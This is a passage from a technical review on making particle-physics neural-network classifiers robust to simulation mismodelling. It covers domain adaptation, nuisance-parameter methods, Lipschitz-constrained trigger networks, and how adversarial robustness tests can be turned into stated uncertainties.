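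CMS first trained the tagger on about 100 million simulated candidates. It then continued training with a dataset network, which compared real and simulated 2018 events in which a Z boson had decayed to two tau leptons. About 76% of the candidates in this control region were genuine tau leptons. In the highest-scoring interval, this adaptation reduced the disagreement between data and simulation from 17.4% to 0.9%.

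That figure comes from the same control region that CMS used for adaptation, so it is not an independent test. Data from 2022 provide a better test because the collision energy and detector conditions were different. In those data, adaptation visibly reduced the disagreement at high scores but did not remove it. Scale factors in both years were closer to one than for the previous version, although CMS had also changed the training sample and some inputs. The new version was slightly worse at rejecting electrons and muons at high momentum and low efficiency. CMS thinks domain adaptation is the likely cause, because it can reduce the network's use of informative features that the simulation describes badly.

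Similar networks now contribute to other physics results. *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (2026) uses gradient reversal to keep muon density as an input even though simulations describe it imperfectly. Muon density is one of the best ways to identify the particle that started an air shower.

Adaptation may have failed even if the network predicts the dataset correctly only 50% of the time, which the Carpet-3 work describes as ideal. Kharuk found that the dataset network's loss settled at $\ln 2$, the value for pure guessing, in both successful and unsuccessful training. In one successful case, a new classifier trained afterwards on the fixed representations could identify the dataset 94% of the time, up from 83% without adaptation. The representation had to include the difference between the simulated and real showers so that the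 network could correct for it. CMS chose $k_1=1$ and $k_2=10$ by comparing the dataset scores of real and simulated events while monitoring how well the tagger classified.

### When the class proportions differ

Alignment compares whole datasets, so it penalizes differences in class proportions. Suppose that half of 1,000 simulated events are signal, but only 100 of 1,000 real events are. If the network classifies the simulation perfectly and gives both datasets the same distribution of representations, it must classify 500 real events as signal, at least 400 of which are background. If each class looked the same in both datasets, a network without alignment could have classified every event correctly.

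Alignment can also fail when both datasets have the same proportion of signal. If half the events in each are signal, a network could represent real signal like simulated background, and real background like simulated signal. The two distributions would then match exactly, but the network would misclassify every real event.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that a network must trade alignment against accuracy when the class proportions differ between the two datasets. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower limit on the combined error across the two datasets that holds for any training algorithm. The *DeepAdversaries* test did not face this problem, because its clean and noisy images showed the same galaxies. Ćiprijanović and colleagues warn that MMD ignores classes and can wrongly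 align a new class of object with a known one.

If physicists know the true proportions, they can reweight the simulation in the alignment loss. In the example, each simulated signal event would get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each background event 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The simulation then has the same effective mix as the data, and only differences in appearance remain. *From raw data to neutrino candidates* (2026), which describes the Baikal-GVD neutrino telescope's analysis chain, gives a similar warning about the distributions of physical parameters and recommends tuning the simulated sample.

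When the proportions are unknown, physicists can estimate them from the classifier's output and its known error rates, as *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) outlines. For two classes, this is the same correction that astronomers use for the merger fraction. It is unreliable if signal or background looks different in the data.

Kharuk studied the same difficulty for a network that predicts energies instead of classes, using the toy air-shower detector described earlier. The table gives the average distance, on a logarithmic scale, that the predicted energies would have to move to match the true energy distribution. A distance of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten in energy.

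| Difference between simulation and data | Without adaptation | With gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the detector's pulses | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal falls with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy distribution only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Fall with distance and energy distribution | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

Gradient reversal worked well when the two datasets had matching energy distributions, but did harm when energy distribution was the only difference between them. When the datasets differed in energy distribution and in other ways, it replaced one error with another of about the same size in the opposite direction.

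Kharuk's remedy recalculates the weights after each pass through the data, using the network's predicted energies. For the largest difference in average energy that Kharuk tested, this lowered the error from 0.09–0.29 to 0.03–0.09. When the energy distributions already matched, reweighting raised the error from 0.008–0.030 to about 0.05. It can also compound errors, because a network that overestimates energies gives too much weight to high-energy simulated events, which makes further overestimates more likely.

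Kharuk also proposes a test of whether to adapt. A separate network learns to compress and reconstruct simulated events, and physicists compare its reconstruction error on real and simulated events. The ratio of the two errors was 1.0 when only the energy distribution differed, and about 20 when either of the other two differences in the table was present alone. These were large, deliberate faults, so it is unclear whether the test could detect a difference of a few percent in a tagger's inputs.

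To choose the strength of adaptation without labels, Kharuk trains several copies of the network from different starting weights and looks for a strength at which their predicted energy distributions agree. The search must exclude very weak adaptation, because the distributions from barely adapted copies also agree but are still wrong, as they were before adaptation. This rule gave errors within 25% of the best achievable in all cases tested.

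### Removing an uncertain parameter or using it as an input

Sometimes physicists know which quantity is uncertain, such as an energy scale that might be 1% too high or too low, and can simulate different values of it. They call such a quantity a *nuisance parameter*, $\nu$. They can either train a classifier whose scores do not depend on $\nu$ or give $\nu$ to the classifier as an extra input.

*Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016), by Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, takes the first approach. According to *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020), it was the first proposal in particle physics to use competing networks against systematic uncertainties. A second network tries to infer $\nu$ from the classifier's score, and the classifier trains to minimise

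$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,L_{\nu}$$

where $L_{\nu}$ is the second network's loss. If the score's distribution is the same for every value of $\nu$, the second network can do no better than guess. Unlike the dataset network, it needs no real data and can work with a continuous parameter. The same method can make a score independent of jet mass to avoid a false peak.

The review *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the alternative, in which developers simulate events with many values of $\nu$ and train a classifier $f(x;\nu)$ that takes $\nu$ as an input along with the measurements $x$. The true value for the real data is unknown, so analysts try a range of values. For each value, they recalculate the scores of all events and compare the data with a simulation that uses the same value. The fit then determines the signal and $\nu$ together.

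An example with two measurements, $a$ and $b$, shows the difference. On average, background has $a=\nu$ and $b=0$, while signal has $a=2+\nu$ and $b=1$. The measurements vary independently, each with a spread of 1. An ordinary classifier trained at $\nu=0$ uses the score $2a+b$ and accepts events above 2.5. A classifier that must be independent of $\nu$ can use only $b$, while one that receives $\nu$ can subtract $\nu$ from $a$.

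| Classifier | Signal and background accepted, $\nu=0$ | Signal and background accepted, $\nu=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% and 13% | 94% and 25% |
| Independent of $\nu$ | 69% and 31% | 69% and 31% |
| Given the correct $\nu$ | 87% and 13% | 87% and 13% |

Making the score independent of $\nu$ weakens class separation here because $a$ separates the classes better than $b$ does. If $a$ were the only measurement, the classifier would have to give every event the same score. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021), by Ghosh and colleagues, includes an extreme case like this, in which a classifier with exact independence cannot separate the classes. Developers can choose a smaller $\lambda$, which improves separation but leaves some dependence on $\nu$.

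Using $\nu$ as an input works well if the data can determine it. In the example, the average of $a$ in a control region with 10,000 background events would measure $\nu$ to within 0.01. The accepted fraction of background would then be uncertain by only 0.2 percentage points. Without such a measurement, an analyst who assumes $\nu=0$ when it is really 0.5 would get the same result as with the ordinary classifier. If the analysis instead allows for every plausible $\nu$, the larger uncertainty cancels much of the extra sensitivity.

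Ghosh and colleagues found that giving the parameter $\nu$ to the network can produce a more sensitive measurement than making the network insensitive to it. Neither method protects against a fault that none of the simulated values of $\nu$ represent. Differences between programs such as Pythia and Herwig are especially difficult to handle because no single parameter connects the programs.

### Soft and collinear particles

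Developers can also restrict what a network can compute. For jets, one restriction comes from the theory of quarks and gluons. Theorists call a jet property infrared and collinear safe if it does not change when the jet gains a particle with almost no energy (a *soft* particle) or when one particle splits into two that travel in the same direction (*collinear* particles). They can calculate such a property as a series of successively smaller corrections.

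*Energy Flow Networks* (2018) builds this condition into the network's structure:

$$\text{score} = F\left(\sum_i z_i\,\Phi(\hat p_i)\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is particle $i$'s share of the jet's energy or momentum, and $\hat p_i$ is its direction. The functions $\Phi$ and $F$ are ordinary neural networks. A particle with almost no energy contributes almost nothing to the sum. If a particle with 30% of the jet's momentum splits into two with 20% and 10% that travel in the same direction, they contribute $0.2\,\Phi+0.1\,\Phi=0.3\,\Phi$, the same as before the split. But the split adds one to the number of particles in the jet, on which Pythia and Herwig disagree.

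Safety in this sense does not ensure robustness. In *Safe but Incalculable* (2023), Bright-Thonney, Nachman and Thaler trained an energy flow network to distinguish simulated jets before and after their quarks and gluons had formed hadrons. The network's AUC was 0.96 for quark jets; it would have been close to 0.5 if the network had been insensitive to this process.

The condition applies to particles that travel in exactly the same direction, but $\Phi$ can still change very rapidly over a small angle. In a simplified version of the network, the team found that $\Phi$ peaked within about 0.02 of the jet's axis, although the jet had a radius of 1. Hadron formation moves particles by small angles, and these shifts caused large changes in the network's score.

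This network was trained specifically to detect hadron formation, so the result is a worst case. The team also trained an energy flow network to separate quark jets from gluon jets using particles from before hadron formation. It lost only a little performance when tested on particles from afterwards, but its design does not guarantee this. *Energy-Energy Flow Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that safety alone is not enough, and proposes a separate measure of a network's sensitivity to hadron formation.

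### A limit on how fast the score can change

Bright-Thonney and colleagues solved the problem of small angles by limiting the slope of both $\Phi$ and $F$. A function $g$ has a *Lipschitz constant* $\lambda$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le \lambda\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Developers can enforce the limit by rescaling the network's weights during training. If each function has a constant of 1, moving 10% of a jet's momentum by an angle of 0.05 changes the score by at most $0.1\times0.05=0.005$. The AUC for detecting hadron formation fell to 0.55 for quark jets and 0.54 for gluon jets.

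Both restrictions were necessary. A network with a limited slope but no energy weighting still almost perfectly distinguished jets before hadron formation from jets after it. Such a network can use the number of particles, which changes even when every particle's direction stays nearly the same.

The limited energy flow network was more robust than the unrestricted version but worse at separating quark jets from gluon jets, and no better at it than a single quantity designed by physicists. The limited network performed almost identically whether it trained on jets before or after hadron formation. The team tested only Pythia's model of hadron formation and did not test errors in the preceding shower.

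### A guaranteed limit in LHCb's trigger

LHCb, an LHC experiment that studies particles containing bottom and charm quarks, uses slope-limited networks to decide which collisions to keep. This selection, called the *trigger*, processes about 30 million collisions a second and discards most of the data permanently.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, developed the method for this purpose. They measure the distance between two events by adding up the changes in all inputs. Their default network has four inputs and $\lambda=2$. If calibration errors shift each input by at most 0.01 on the network's scale, the slope-limited part $g$ satisfies

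$$|\Delta g| \le 2\times(0.01+0.01+0.01+0.01) = 0.08$$

This holds for every event and every combination of shifts of that size, whether or not anyone has found the worst one.

LHCb also wants scores to rise with certain inputs, such as the distance a particle travels before it decays. Very large distances in the training data come mostly from background, for example from particles that hit detector material. An unrestricted network therefore learned to reject them, although unusually long-lived particles could be a sign of new physics. Kitouni and colleagues prevent this by adding a term for each such input:

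$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda\sum_{i\in I}x_i$$

The set $I$ contains the inputs that should raise the score. The slope of $g$ in any input is between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, so after the addition the slope for these inputs is between 0 and $2\lambda$. If two of the four inputs belong to $I$, the limit in the example rises from 0.08 to $2\times0.02+4\times0.02=0.12$.

In simulation, this network accepted heavy particles at a nearly constant rate once their lifetimes exceeded a few picoseconds, but its overall efficiency was a few percent lower. It also ran four times faster than the method it replaced.

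Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, describe larger versions with 9 and 17 inputs for decays to two and three charged particles. They chose each slope limit so that changes within the detector's resolution could not greatly alter the score. When tested on a type of decay that was not in its training data, the smaller network accepted more of the particles with very long flight distances than an unrestricted network did. Its efficiency still fell at the longest distances, because other inputs for those events looked more like background and the network was not required to be monotonic in them. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that LHCb has adopted these networks in its trigger for the current data-taking period.

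A slope limit can also bound the error in a physical result. If a shift changes a score by at most 0.12, only events within 0.12 of the threshold can change class. If 3% of all signal events have scores up to 0.12 above the threshold, the shift can lower the signal efficiency by at most three percentage points. This is an upper limit on the error, which an attack does not provide.

The value of $\lambda$ means little without the scores' distances to the threshold. Kitouni and colleagues point out that dividing any classifier's output by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with a constant of 1 and the same decisions. This also divides every score's distance to the threshold by that constant, so the classifier is no more robust.

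The guarantee also weakens as the number of inputs grows. For a tagger with 184 inputs, shifts of 0.01 in each and $\lambda=2$ would give a limit of 3.68, which could exceed the distance of most events from the threshold. Physicists could get a tighter limit if they knew the total shift was smaller, or they could scale the inputs so that the network responds less to the uncertain ones. A limit calculated for small calibration errors does not cover missing tracks.

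## Turning a test result into a stated uncertainty

An adversarial test of a classifier produces a number, such as a fooling ratio of 3% or a drop in signal efficiency from 0.600 to 0.580. A published measurement needs an uncertainty, which describes how far the result is likely to be from the true value. Physicists have no agreed method for converting the test result into that uncertainty.

### Three ways to read an attack

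Nachman and Shimmin treat an attack as a rough bound. Let $W$ be the largest error that any mismodelling within the chosen limits could cause, $A$ the error that the attack found, and $T$ the error in the real data. If the real mismodelling also lies within the limits, then

$$A \le W \quad\text{and}\quad T \le W$$

Neither inequality relates $A$ to $T$. Suppose an attack lowers the efficiency by two percentage points, but a better search would have lowered it by five. The true error could then be four points, or zero. Nachman and Shimmin therefore call $A$ a "lower bound for the upper bound" and treat a large $A$ only as a reason to examine the analysis more closely. For a slope-limited network, the design sets an upper limit on $W$.

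Bechtle and colleagues propose a rule for when to add an uncertainty. Physicists add none if the corrected fooling ratio, which leaves out attacks that a detector network catches, is within the known systematic uncertainties and that network flags similar fractions of real and simulated events. Otherwise they look for a physical cause. If they find none, they consider an additional uncertainty, but the rule does not set its size.

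The rationale for the rule is that the known uncertainties already cover an effect of the same size, which is true only if both describe the same error. Two independent errors of 3% combine to 4.2%, so a second error can matter even if it is no larger than the first. The corrected ratio also applies only to an analysis that discards flagged events. Physicists who keep those events should use the uncorrected ratio, which was about ten times higher in the Higgs test.

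Flek and colleagues, who include most of the same physicists, interpret the change in performance as an envelope within an assumed error model. They set limits on each input in advance from the detector's resolution, and use the resulting shift in efficiency to estimate the classifier's sensitivity. They state that this shift is not guaranteed to exist as a bias in nature, and they expect it to be smaller than the established uncertainties in a realistic analysis.

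They also suggest comparing the original network with one retrained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked events, testing both on ordinary events. For top-quark pairs, the two networks' efficiencies differ by 0.003 ± 0.006, compared with a difference of 0.020 from the attack. These two differences measure different things. The retrained network is a different classifier, and physicists can simulate its efficiency directly, so the difference between the networks is not an error in either efficiency.

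### How a nuisance parameter enters a fit

Physicists usually include a systematic uncertainty by adding a nuisance parameter to the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknown quantities. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (van Dyk and Lyons, 2023) writes this likelihood as a product of two factors, one for the main data and one for a separate measurement of the nuisance parameter.

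In the earlier counting example, the analysis expects 2,480 background events and assumes an efficiency of 0.600. Suppose that calibration has an uncertainty of 1.5%. If $\theta$ is the calibration error in units of that uncertainty, the expected count and the likelihood are

$$n(S,\theta) = 0.600\,(1+0.015\,\theta)\,S + 2{,}480$$

$$L(S,\theta) = \text{Poisson}\big(N;\,n(S,\theta)\big)\times e^{-\theta^2/2}$$

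The last factor is the *constraint term*, which assigns lower likelihood to larger calibration errors. If $N=8{,}480$, the best fit is $S=10{,}000$ with $\theta=0$. But $S=10{,}150$ with $\theta=-1$ predicts almost the same count, and the constraint term lowers its likelihood by only 39%. For each value of $S$, physicists record the likelihood at the best-fitting $\theta$. The resulting curve is the *profile likelihood*. It gives an uncertainty of 2.1%, which combines 1.5% from counting and 1.5% from calibration. A Bayesian analysis instead averages the likelihood over $\theta$, weighting each value by its probability.

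A simpler method is to repeat the analysis with $\theta$ shifted by one unit and add the change to the statistical error in quadrature. It gives the same answer here, but it ignores the information about $\theta$ in the main data. Van Dyk and Lyons illustrate this by fitting a straight line to three closely spaced points. The fitted slope was negative, but adding a separate measurement of the line's intercept made it positive. The simpler method would have kept the negative slope and given it a larger error.

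Large fits use many such parameters. *Study of constraint and impact of a nuisance parameter* (2018) cites a measurement of the Higgs boson's properties with 214 of them, and notes that the fit can make an uncertainty much smaller than its initial estimate. For example, if the main data independently determine the efficiency to 1%, the 1.5% calibration uncertainty shrinks to 0.8%. This reduction is valid if one parameter describes the error correctly. But if the efficiency error differs between low and high momentum, the plentiful low-momentum jets will determine $\theta$, and the fit will wrongly apply that value to the other jets.

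### A worst case has no probability

A constraint term needs a central value and a width. *Dark Matter Search with the DEAP-3600 Detector* (2026) takes both from calibration data or from events at energies outside the search region. An attack provides neither. If physicists entered a 3.3% shift from an attack as a Gaussian standard deviation, they would be claiming a 32% chance that the true error is larger than 3.3%, but the attack doesn't measure that chance.

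Theorists have the same difficulty with calculations that leave out unknown terms. One response is to give the error a range but no preferred value. *Extra doublets* (2013) describes one such scheme, Rfit, in which a nuisance parameter moves freely between −1 and 1 and several such errors on one quantity add linearly. *Phenomenology of Left-Right Models in the quark sector* (2016) compares Rfit with an adaptive method, in which the permitted range grows with the confidence level. Charles, Descotes-Genon and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling theoretical uncertainties in phenomenological analyses for particle physics*, call the choice of range important but arbitrary.

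For an attack, the range depends on how far each input may move. Flek and colleagues allow three standard deviations, and a limit of two would generally produce a smaller shift. Fixing the limit in advance prevents physicists from choosing the answer they want, but it does not make the result a probability. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) develops a way for a fit to treat the size of the error as unknown, but someone would still have to decide how uncertain that size is.

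Nachman and Shimmin point out that established methods have a similar weakness. Physicists often use a single nuisance parameter for the difference between two simulation programs, which is unlikely to represent every possible fault in a space of hundreds of inputs. The ATLAS paper *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) acknowledges that some systematic uncertainties are not based on a separate measurement, and sets the form of their constraint terms by convention. *Refinable modeling for unbinned SMEFT analyses* (2024) likewise treats all systematic uncertainties "heuristically in the same way", although not all have a clear interpretation. The objection therefore applies to more than attacks, but it is still a good reason to keep an attack's result separate from measured uncertainties.

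### A fooling ratio is not a change in yield

A fooling ratio includes every event that changes class, even though changes in opposite directions can cancel in a measured rate. Suppose the counting example starts with 10,000 signal and 20,000 background events, and a perturbation changes the class of 200 of them.

| Events that change class | Change in accepted events | Error in the measured rate |
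|---|---|---|
| 100 signal events leave, 100 background events enter | 0 | None |
| 200 signal events leave | −200 | 3.3% too low |
| 100 signal and 100 background events leave | −200 | 3.3% too low |

The fooling ratio is 0.67% in every row. An attack that maximizes wrong decisions tends to produce the first row, because it pushes signal out and background in. This lowers the significance of a search but can leave a counted rate almost unchanged. To find the worst error in a rate, the tester should attack the rate itself and push both classes in the same direction.

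Bechtle and colleagues' proposed rule has no step for converting a fooling ratio into a change in yield. Flek and colleagues report efficiencies, but at a fixed background rejection instead of a fixed threshold, and they leave the effects on event yields and parameter fits to future work.

### What calibration already covers

If real events differed from simulation in the same way as attacked events do, physicists would see part of the difference when they measured the scale factor. Adding the whole shift from the attack to the calibration uncertainty would then count that part twice.

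A tester can check this by altering the calibration sample and the analysis sample in the same way. If $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_a$ are their original efficiencies and primes mark the altered ones, the relative error that remains after calibration is

$$r = \frac{\varepsilon_a'/\varepsilon_a}{\varepsilon_c'/\varepsilon_c} - 1$$

If both efficiencies fall by 3.3%, $r$ is zero and calibration corrects the shift completely. The test needs to apply one rule to both samples, such as Nachman and Shimmin's second network, because two separate attacks, each designed to do the most damage to its own sample, would not represent a single fault.

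Nachman and Shimmin propose attacking the whole procedure, including the definitions of the control and signal regions and every quantity physicists will compare with data. Bechtle and colleagues add that the signal region may have faults that the control region lacks, in which case calibration would not help.

Physicists already make a similar distinction when they fit backgrounds. *Search for electroweak production of supersymmetric particles in compressed mass spectra* (2022) describes an option that keeps the total count in chosen regions fixed while a nuisance parameter varies. The parameter then affects only the extrapolation from those regions to others, which the control data cannot correct.

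### Smaller stated errors that are less accurate

If developers train a classifier to ignore one variation of the simulation, the corresponding nuisance parameter has almost no effect on the fit. The stated uncertainty then shrinks, but the true error may not, as Ghosh and Nachman found with the W-boson tagger described earlier.

In their test with single top quarks, the ordinary classifier had a background rejection of about 75 at a signal efficiency of 10%, and the rejection was about 15% lower with the more complete calculation. Training against changes in the calculation's arbitrary scale cut the rejection roughly in half, but the difference between the two calculations stayed the same or grew. Physicists using a classifier trained this way would have a less sensitive analysis and an error bar that was too small.

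Adding the third simulation to the training would not solve the problem, because the training would always leave out some other variation. Ghosh and Nachman advise against training away theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of nuisance parameters.

Adversarial training carries the same risk. The top-quark network that Flek and colleagues retrained on mixed events no longer lost efficiency on attacked events. An uncertainty based on that attack would therefore fall from two percentage points to about zero, although the network might still be sensitive to changes that were not in its training data. Physicists should keep at least one kind of mismodelling out of the training and use it only for the final test.

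Since then, theorists have tried to identify the missing parameters. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) assigns a nuisance parameter to each independent source of theory uncertainty and uses the same parameter in every prediction it affects. Scale variations cannot provide such shared parameters. *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of α_s from Drell-Yan* (2025), which concerns measuring the strength of the strong force from pairs of leptons, concludes that scale variations cannot reliably propagate uncertainties when correlations between predictions matter. The new parameters describe calculations that proceed by successive corrections, so they do not cover the choice between Pythia's and Herwig's models of hadron formation.

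### A public test of stated uncertainties

Physicists can test a stated uncertainty on simulated experiments. If they quote intervals at 68% confidence, about 68% of the intervals should contain the true value. The fraction that contain it is the *coverage*. The 2024 FAIR Universe Higgs uncertainty challenge ranked entries by the coverage and width of their intervals.

*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to measure how often Higgs bosons decay to two tau leptons. Participants received 280 million simulated collisions, each described by 28 quantities. They had to report an interval for $\mu$, the number of Higgs events divided by the number that the standard theory predicts. The organisers tested each method on simulated experiments in which they had changed $\mu$ and six nuisance parameters by amounts unknown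 to the participants.

| Nuisance parameter | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|
| Energy scale of tau leptons | 1% |
| Energy scale of jets | 1% |
| Extra noise in missing transverse energy | Random in each event |
| Total background | 0.1% |
| Background from top-quark pairs | 2% |
| Background from pairs of W or Z bosons | 25% |

An average experiment with $\mu=1$ contains 1,015 Higgs events and about 1,050,000 background events. A 0.1% error in the total background is therefore about as large as the whole signal, so simply counting all events would be useless.

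If $w$ is the average width of the intervals and $c$ is their coverage, the score is

$$\text{score} = -\ln\big[(w+0.01)\,f(c)\big]$$

The penalty $f$ is 1 if the coverage is within two standard errors of 68.27%, which for 100 experiments is the range from 59% to 78%. Outside that range, the penalty rises steeply. It rises faster when the intervals are too narrow, because particle physicists consider it worse to underestimate an uncertainty than to overestimate it. A coverage of 50% affects the score as much as making the intervals about 15 times wider, and a coverage of 87% as much as making them about nine times wider.

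*Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) reports a tie for first place. In the final test of 1,000 trials with 100 experiments each, a team from Vienna scored −0.582 and Ibrahim Elsharkawy scored −0.576, a difference too small to rank them reliably. Yota Hashizume came third with −2.16.

The Vienna team trained networks to estimate how the probability of each event changes with the nuisance parameters, then fitted those parameters together with $\mu$. The team's expected interval was 20% narrower than one from a conventional fit to histograms of classifier scores. Elsharkawy trained a classifier on 1,000 mixtures with different shifts and fitted $\mu$ together with the two energy scales. He then used simulated experiments to find the range of true values compatible with each estimate. Benato and colleagues found that the two methods' results were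 only weakly correlated, which suggests a better method is possible.

These results show that physicists can include known distortions in a fit without losing coverage. But the organisers gave participants a program that produced all six distortions, and they acknowledge that the test does not cover unexpected ones. An adversarial perturbation may have no parameter that physicists could include in the fit.

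A follow-up challenge asked participants to estimate two properties of the universe from maps of *weak lensing*, the slight distortion of galaxy images by intervening matter. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports coverages of 65–72% for the leading entries, close to the ideal 68%. The entry that did best on cosmological models from the training data was not among the leaders on ten new models. All the maps came from the same simulation program, so the test does not show how the entries would perform if that program were wrong. The second phase of the challenge is about detecting data that differ from the training data.

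### A two-point shift and a 1.5% calibration error

The analysis described earlier accepted 8,480 events and measured 10,000 signal events, with errors of 1.5% from counting and 1.5% from calibration. An attack lowers the classifier's efficiency from 0.600 to 0.580, while the threshold and the accepted background are assumed to stay fixed. If this shift were present in the real data and calibration did not correct it, the measured rate would be 3.3% too low.

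The three proposals lead to different decisions. Nachman and Shimmin would examine the analysis more closely, because the shift is more than twice the calibration error. Bechtle and colleagues would require analysts to look for the cause of a corrected fooling ratio above 1.5% and possibly add an uncertainty. Flek and colleagues would quote 3.3% as an envelope.

The most useful next step is to alter the calibration sample in the same way. If its efficiency falls from 0.650 to 0.632, or by 2.8%, the error that remains after calibration is $0.967/0.972-1$, or −0.6%. Adding this in quadrature would raise the total uncertainty only from 2.1% to 2.2%. The paper can report 10,000 ± 150 (statistical) ± 150 (calibration) and give the 0.6% separately as a robustness test result.

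Suppose the calibration sample does not contain the kind of event that the attack affects. The efficiency measured on it then does not change, and the full 3.3% remains. The table shows how often an interval of one stated error on either side of the result would contain the true rate, depending on whether the shift is real.

| Treatment of the 3.3% shift | Stated error | Coverage if there is no shift | Coverage if the shift is real |
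|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.1% | 68% | 28% |
| Any value up to ±3.3% equally likely | 2.9% | 82% | 41% |
| Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.3% | 4.0% | 94% | 61% |
| Added linearly to the other errors | 5.5% | 99% | 84% |

No row has the right coverage in both cases, because the right choice depends on the unknown probability of the shift. The physicists should first look for a calibration sample that contains the affected events. If none exists, the clearest report is 10,000 with a measured uncertainty of 2.1%, followed by a separate statement that mismodelling within the stated limits could make the rate at least 3.3% too low. "At least" is necessary because a stronger attack might find a larger error.

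Combining the result with other experiments may require a single number. The Gaussian treatment is then a reasonable compromise, because its coverage is not far below 68% if the shift is real, but the paper should say that the Gaussian's width is a convention. If a 3.3% shift would change the conclusion, as in a narrow exclusion of a theory, the physicists should calculate the result with and without the shift and claim the exclusion only if it holds in both cases.

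### What a paper should publish

Other physicists can repeat a robustness test only if they know both the attack and the analysis it targets. Bechtle and colleagues provide a table of attack settings, results from ten separately trained networks, and code with a working example. Benato and colleagues released their events, the program that distorts them and the scoring code, and kept 120 million further events private for later checks. A paper that uses an attack to support an uncertainty should include:

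- **The classifier and its data:** the trained network, the steps that prepare its inputs, the threshold, and either the test events or the settings needed to simulate them.
- **The limits:** how far each input may move, which inputs stay fixed, which measurement supports each limit, and whether the team chose the limits before seeing the results.
- **The search:** the algorithm, the number and size of its steps, the number of starting points, and whether it used the true class of each event.
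- **The checks that the altered events passed:** the tests, their thresholds and the sample size. Nachman and Shimmin, for example, accepted an attack only if the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of background jets before and after it was below 0.04 for mass and momentum and 0.02 for the score.
- **The effect on the analysis:** how many signal and background events enter and leave the selection at the fixed threshold, in each mass interval if the analysis looks for a peak, and how much these numbers vary between retrained networks.
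- **Comparisons:** the effect of random shifts of the same size, and of at least one kind of mismodelling that the team did not use in training.
- **The calibration:** the scale factor before and after altering the calibration sample, and the error that remains in the analysis sample.
- **The stated uncertainty:** how the result enters the fit, which other uncertainties it may overlap with, and what the measurement would be without it.

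The code is more useful than the altered events alone, because those events show where one network fails. A physicist with a different or retrained network has to run the search again to find that network's weak points.
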